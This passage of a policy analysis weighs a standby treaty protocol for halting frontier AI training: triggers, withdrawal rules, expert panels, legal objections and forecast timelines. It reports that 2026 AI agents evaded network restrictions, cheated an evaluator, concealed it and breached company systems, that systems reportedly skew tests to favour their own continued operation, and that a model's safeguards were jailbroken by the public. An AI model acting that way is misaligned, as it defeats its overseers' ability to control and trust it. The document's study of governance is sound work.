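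The protocol could enter into force once the United States, China and a modest number of other states had ratified it. Naming the two countries would be simpler than setting a percentage, because a percentage high enough to protect the United States from acting without China would also help smaller holders block the treaty. The test-ban treaty shows the danger of naming states, since each one named can block entry into force, but it named 44 and this protocol would name only two. The United States and China would probably insist on a veto anyway, and naming only them would avoid giving one to any other state.

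### Joining and leaving

Framework conventions usually let only their own parties join a protocol, but the law of treaties does not require this. The United States ratified two protocols to the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 2002 without ratifying the convention. A halt protocol could likewise be open to any state. A government that dislikes a broad AI convention, for example because of its rules on sharing economic benefits, might still accept a halt. The protocol would then need its own decision-making body, since some of its members would not belong to the convention's conference.

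Opening the protocol to all states would also let negotiators give it separate withdrawal rules. Under the climate treaties, a state that leaves the convention automatically leaves the agreements under it. A halt protocol could instead keep a state bound until it withdraws from the protocol itself.

Trade rules could encourage states to join before any halt began. Scher and colleagues propose normally approving sales of AI chips between members and refusing sales to outsiders. They propose stricter rules for chip-making equipment, even between members, because a state could join, build factories and then withdraw. Similar rules on trade with non-parties helped the Montreal Protocol gain members.

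Existing proposals differ on how much notice a departing state should give. Both draft treaties require twelve months, during which the state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months. Finke worries mainly that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members giving four months' notice could leave in time to stay ahead.

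That reasoning works less well for a dormant halt. Suppose a government sees in January that others are likely to activate the halt in June. If the protocol required four months' notice to withdraw, the government could leave by May, but if it required twelve, the government would have to observe the halt for the first seven months.

Negotiators could borrow a stronger rule from the 1980 weapons convention, which keeps a departing state bound until any war it is fighting has ended. A halt protocol could keep a state bound until the halt was over, even if its notice period had ended. Some governments would refuse to join on those terms. Finke thinks that states will want a plausible way out, particularly because their views on AI may change quickly, and that too little freedom makes violations more likely.

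### Relaxing and ending a halt

Governments would be more willing to start a halt if they knew how it could end, but existing treaties offer little help. Finke surveyed a range of arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly deal with one state leaving.

The parties could end a halt based on a computing limit gradually, raising the limit each time they agreed that a condition had been met. It would be hard to write conditions that reflect the real risk and that everyone can check. A period without serious AI incidents would be easy to check, but it would be little evidence that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause an incident on purpose. A panel of experts could judge the risk more directly, but governments might disagree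 with the panel about which risks mattered.

Tests of safeguards have a similar weakness. Finke describes an AI system that people spent 3,000 hours trying to trick into producing harmful content. Testers often succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but nobody succeeded on all of them. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days. A system could therefore pass a test written into a treaty and still be unsafe in ordinary use.

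Good conditions for relaxing the restrictions are hard to write now, so Finke would start the restrictions first and let a new organisation propose the conditions. The conditions would have to address AI systems escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The agreement would last five years. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by then, they could extend it by two years or let it end.

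A standby protocol would need to change this timetable so that the five years ran from the day of activation. Otherwise the halt might expire before it began. The organisation could still start work as soon as the protocol entered into force, and might have the conditions ready before a halt began.

The default outcome if governments cannot agree matters even more than the number of years. Under Finke's plan, a state that wanted the halt to end could refuse every proposed condition and extension, then wait for the halt to expire. The agreement by Scher and colleagues has no end date, so a council member that wanted the halt to continue could block any amendment to end it. An end date would make the protocol easier to ratify but would leave the halt weakest as expiry approached. Developers who expected it to lapse could use the last years to build data centres and stockpile chips. Scher and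 colleagues would let the council cap annual chip production, partly to stop a country from preparing to race ahead after leaving.

### Legal objections

Lawmakers may object that they cannot approve a duty if other governments will decide when it starts. The Montreal Protocol is a partial answer, because its members accepted in advance that a majority could tighten their limits. But a halt would affect a much more valuable industry than the Protocol did, and a decision binding between governments may not be enforceable in national courts. In 2006 a US appeals court held that some decisions by the Protocol's parties on exemptions for a pesticide were not enforceable as American law. The court thought treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about giving lawmaking power to an international body.

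A standby protocol could avoid much of this problem by requiring each state to pass its own law before joining. That law would set the lower ceiling and direct the government to enforce it once the halt was active. Legislators would then have voted on the actual restriction, and the international decision would determine only its timing. A later legislature could still repeal the law, so the secretariat would have to check that it stayed in force.

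Governments might also argue that circumstances had changed so much that the treaty no longer bound them. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rarely allows this. The change must be one the parties did not foresee, and it must remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform the duties they still have to perform. Finke thinks the argument might succeed if a country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. Negotiators could make it harder to call that situation unforeseen by describing it in the protocol and saying how members should respond, for example by holding an emergency meeting.

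The clauses on force in both drafts are harder to defend. They let members sabotage or attack data centres as a last resort, even in countries that never joined, and describe this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training an AI system is not an armed attack. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger could develop too fast for states to wait, and point to the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Those strikes show that states sometimes use force to stop a technology, not that doing so is lawful. A standby protocol could omit these clauses and rely on trade restrictions and the Security Council, although any permanent member could then veto action against itself.

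## Who would activate the halt, and whether they would do it in time

A standby protocol would not stop AI development until somebody decided to begin the halt, no matter how many states had ratified it. Negotiators could tie that decision to the size of a training run, a test of what AI systems can do, a serious incident, a finding by experts, or a vote by governments. Their choice would affect how long developers kept training after the danger became clear.

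### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | Who decides | How people could game or dispute it | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | Testers, using a score fixed in advance | Developers withhold evidence, or a system hides its ability | Within months |
| Computing threshold | Inspectors who check declared training runs | Developers shift work to stages that do not count | Within about a year |
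| Serious incident | Investigators or governments | Companies hide it, or blame ordinary security failures | Slowly, but harm has already occurred |
| Expert panel's finding | Panel members | Governments attack the panel's membership or framing | Slowly, if the panel can report at any time |
| Political vote | Governments | Opponents bargain over other demands | Never, but it may come late |

A test score seems the most direct measure of danger. One possible score is the length of the software tasks a system can finish, measured by how long they take a person. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, cites a study in which this length doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, systems would reach a protocol trigger set at ten times the current length in 13 to 23 months.

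Nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it is dangerous. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to forecast when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They could not tell what task length that would require, or whether any finite length would be enough.

Test results can also mislead. The UN panel reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and skewing the results to favour their own continued operation. Companies control much of the other evidence. METR, an independent evaluator, found that models from Anthropic, which makes Claude, were improving almost twice as fast as before. 凤凰网's *Anthropic推迟下一代AI模型训练至明年1月 呼吁立法限制AI自我进化* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered important because it was commercially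 sensitive.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a further problem, raised by the researcher Luca Righetti. A system that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a system that answers biology questions may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests starting with evidence that would convince politicians, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with AI, and working backwards to a practical test. Governments would find the results of such a trial harder to dismiss, but it would take time.

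Inspectors can apply a computing threshold to a planned run, before the system exists, but choosing the number is difficult. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds for regulation from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the initial training or also later refinement and use. Because training methods keep improving, one proposal would have governments review the number at least once a year, and another every couple of months.

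Events between May and July 2026 provided a test case for an incident trigger. AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

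Whether this would have started a halt depends on the protocol's wording. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. People did stop these agents, so a trigger based on that definition might not have applied, but one that covered any break-in by AI agents would have applied.

Governments could also have argued about the cause. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They also question why it chose this incident for its first brief. The panel accepts that basic cybersecurity failures are the default explanation, but it is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. A government that opposed a halt could agree with the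 critics and propose better security instead.

An expert panel can weigh all these kinds of evidence together, and a vote lets governments act on whatever persuades them. Neither depends on a number that might become obsolete. A panel's finding followed by a vote therefore looks more workable than a fixed score, although it gives opponents two chances to cause delay.

### Forethought's one-month pause

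The research group Forethought has sketched a plan that relies on an expert panel. Governments would agree in advance on a threshold for the start of an "intelligence explosion", when AI speeds up technological progress about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. The panel would use measures of AI ability, AI investment and the wider economy as a guide, but would make the final decision itself on whether the threshold had been reached. It would have to act before AI posed a serious risk of taking control or one country became far more powerful than the rest, but not until politicians could see that the change was near.

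The United States would promise beforehand to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel declared the threshold crossed. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on AI and on other subjects that rapid progress would make urgent, such as space resources and new weapons. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, though the United States would probably still make the final decisions.

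One objection is that the United States might see no reason to stop if it was ahead. Forethought answers that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first, and that leaders may fear an upheaval that could cost them their own power. Another objection is that grand plans such as the League of Nations have failed. Forethought replies that more specific treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, have done much better. A third is that the new treaties would have no force once the United States had overwhelming power. Forethought suggests that the country might keep to them anyway, or that delegates could add guarantees, such as moving further development into an international project.

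The replies about timing are less reassuring. The leading country can pause for a month without losing its lead only if it is more than a month ahead. Forethought expects it will be, but concedes that the plan might fail if it isn't. If the advance in AI took only days or weeks, the convention would meet too late. Forethought considers this very unlikely, and adds that governments could agree in advance to start the pause as soon as the panel declared the threshold crossed. With that change, the plan would closely resemble a standby protocol.

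One month is also very little time to write treaties, since even the climate convention took well over a year. With a standby protocol, governments would not have to draft the halt itself in a crisis, but they would still have to decide what should follow it.

### The conditional treaty of 2025

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would pause individual systems rather than the whole industry. A network of AI safety institutes, most of them government bodies that test AI, would set a computing threshold and revise it as methods changed. Public bodies would test each system above the threshold during development, at intervals the institutes approved. Other auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes decided that a system posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that its development paused. Scholefield and colleagues consider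 American and Chinese membership essential, and the treaty would ideally cover military systems too.

It is unclear whether the proposal would require a pause if the institutes could not decide whether a system posed an unacceptable risk, or disagreed with one another. Under the proposal, they should be convinced that the system does not pose such a risk, but a pause is required only if they determine that it does. An institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on systems developed in its own country, so the United States and China might each have to accept the other's judgment. In early 2025, China did not yet have an official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

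Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that computing power is an imperfect guide to risk, so they treat the threshold as a first filter and would let the institutes add other measures. No existing test can certify that a system is safe, so they would combine tests with the other audits and ask developers for a structured argument that the risk is low. Some researchers think governments cannot conclude such a treaty in the near future. Scholefield and colleagues reply that the danger is severe and crosses borders, and that parts of the plan, such as security audits, could start sooner. They also accept that people may respond only to actual harm, and recommend requiring companies to report incidents so that evidence reaches the public earlier.

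### What the existing expert bodies may do

The UN panel cannot start a halt, or even recommend one. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and allows additional briefs on particular subjects. The panel reviews existing research and is not allowed to cover military AI. Its members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and their findings do not go through UN approval.

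In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions. Its September brief on the OpenAI incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), explains that stopping the agents involved does not show that people can reliably control more capable ones. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

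The panel's next annual report is due for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot order anything. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes agreement harder.

The International AI Safety Report has even less formal power. Thirty countries and representatives of the European Union and the UN agreed to it at a summit in Britain in November 2023. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* describes the job as synthesising scientific evidence. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel. The panel cites the report's 2026 edition for its finding that AI continues to improve through new training techniques and more computing power while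 systems are in use. To start a halt, the report's contributors would first have to become a permanent body with members, rules and a role in a treaty.

The UN panel would need fewer changes. A halt protocol could require the panel to answer a factual question, such as whether AI can now do most AI research without people, and set out the legal consequences of the answer, so the panel would not have to recommend a policy. It would still need access to company data, authority to consider military systems, and a rule for reaching a decision when its members disagree. At present it publishes findings that have broad support, and no member has to endorse every point. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms in the session that opens in September 2027.

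These changes would make appointments to the panel far more contentious. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reports that an American official has already complained that the selection was "nontransparent" and said "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former UN negotiator for developing countries, warns that scientific bodies lose authority unless they balance credibility with political legitimacy. That balance would be harder to keep if a finding could shut down part of an industry.

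### From a finding to stopped training

How long it takes to stop training depends mostly on procedure. The table compares the 2007 ozone decision on HCFCs with the shortest periods that ozone adjustments allow and with a procedure designed for emergencies. The last row applies the growth in task length that the UN panel cites.

| Step | HCFC decision | Shortest ozone periods | Emergency procedure |
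|---|---|---|---|
| Finding to vote | About 13 months | 6 months | 2 days |
| Vote to legal effect | About 8 months | 7 months | Same day |
| Legal effect to stopped activity | About 19 months | None | 8 days |
| Total | About 40 months | 13 months | 10 days |
| Growth in AI task length meanwhile | 50-fold to 1,000-fold | 4-fold to 10-fold | 3 to 6 percent |

The two-day vote matches the time EU governments took to adopt temporary protection after the Commission proposed it. The eight days are an assumption, with one day to notify developers and a week for inspectors to confirm that training has stopped. Developers can pause a run quickly. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work on their models in 2026. But a week would be enough for inspectors only if they already knew where the chips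 were and had access to the sites.

Experts also need time to reach a finding. The UN panel published its brief about two months after the events it examined. At that pace, and with the emergency procedure added, training would stop roughly 70 days after the incident.

Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that under new rules Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. If experts reached a finding on the day a model finished training, an emergency halt could take effect within Anthropic's 14 days. If they needed two months, the halt would come too late for a 60-day waiting period but in time for a 90-day one. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety group, considers both waiting periods too short to contain the risk, according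 to 凤凰网.

### The forecasts

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. That is roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

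The forecasters' main evidence is METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. METR would not be surprised if the true rate was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters' methods give arrival dates for the AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly and accept that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

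Their earlier forecasts were for later dates. In August, even the most aggressive member of the team, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. At the start of the year, he had expected AI to replace a company's software engineers, an easier milestone, in late 2029. By April his estimate was mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

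The next table shows the latest date a finding could be made if training had to stop before AI reached a dangerous level. The 2039 row shows what a much longer wait would mean and is not a forecast.

| Dangerous level reached | HCFC pace | Shortest ozone periods | Emergency procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | March 2024 | June 2026 | June 2027 |
| Mid-2028 | March 2025 | June 2027 | June 2028 |
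| End of 2029 | August 2026 | November 2028 | December 2029 |
| End of 2039 | August 2036 | November 2038 | December 2039 |

If the November forecast is right, even the shortest ozone periods would be too long for much of 2027. If AI advances more slowly, they could be short enough, but experts would have to reach their finding more than a year before the danger arrived, and governments would have to vote about seven months before it. That would be hard, given how much the AI Futures Project changed its forecast in three months. The emergency procedure would require far less foresight. All these dates assume that the protocol is already in force, and for a danger in mid-2027, governments would have only about seven months to write and ratify one.

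### How a standby protocol could change behaviour now

States might sign a standby protocol because they expect never to be bound by it. One reader of the Forethought sketch suggested that some leaders who do not believe in an intelligence explosion would make larger concessions if they thought they would never have to honour them. This could help negotiators win strict terms, but those governments might try to leave when a halt became likely. Requiring inspections and chip reporting from the start would discourage insincere membership, because a government would have to accept some intrusion before any halt began.

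Anthropic's record shows how a promise can weaken before it takes effect. The company had pledged never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports. Nine months later, the company delayed its next model anyway to improve security and alignment. A state could not drop a treaty duty that easily, but it might also argue that stopping would not help while its rivals continued. That argument would be weaker against a halt that bound the main competitors than against a promise by one of them.

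Developers may also race to finish their largest runs before a halt. They are already racing, so a protocol might not add much pressure, but a long gap between a finding and a halt would give them a clear deadline. They could probably finish another generation of systems in thirteen months, but could do very little in ten days. Negotiators could also reduce the reward for rushing by restricting the use of any system that developers hurried to complete after the finding. The Montreal Protocol similarly based its limits on 1986 levels, the year before governments adopted it, so that companies could not earn a higher limit by producing more afterwards.

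A more serious objection is that politicians could use the standby text as a reason to do nothing now. Forethought regards immediate regulation as the strongest alternative to its plan. It replies that a planned convention would encourage more preparation, because researchers and officials would have a definite event to prepare for. No comparable case shows which effect would be larger. The objection is stronger for anyone who accepts the November forecast. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, rather than a standby text.

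The best argument for a standby text is that political support for a halt may come suddenly, after an incident, and fade before governments can write a treaty. EU ministers could respond to the invasion of Ukraine within days because they already had a directive. In the summer of 2026, AI companies decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume. With a protocol in force, governments could have voted on a halt that July. The United States might well have opposed it, but would have had to do so publicly while the incident was still in the news.
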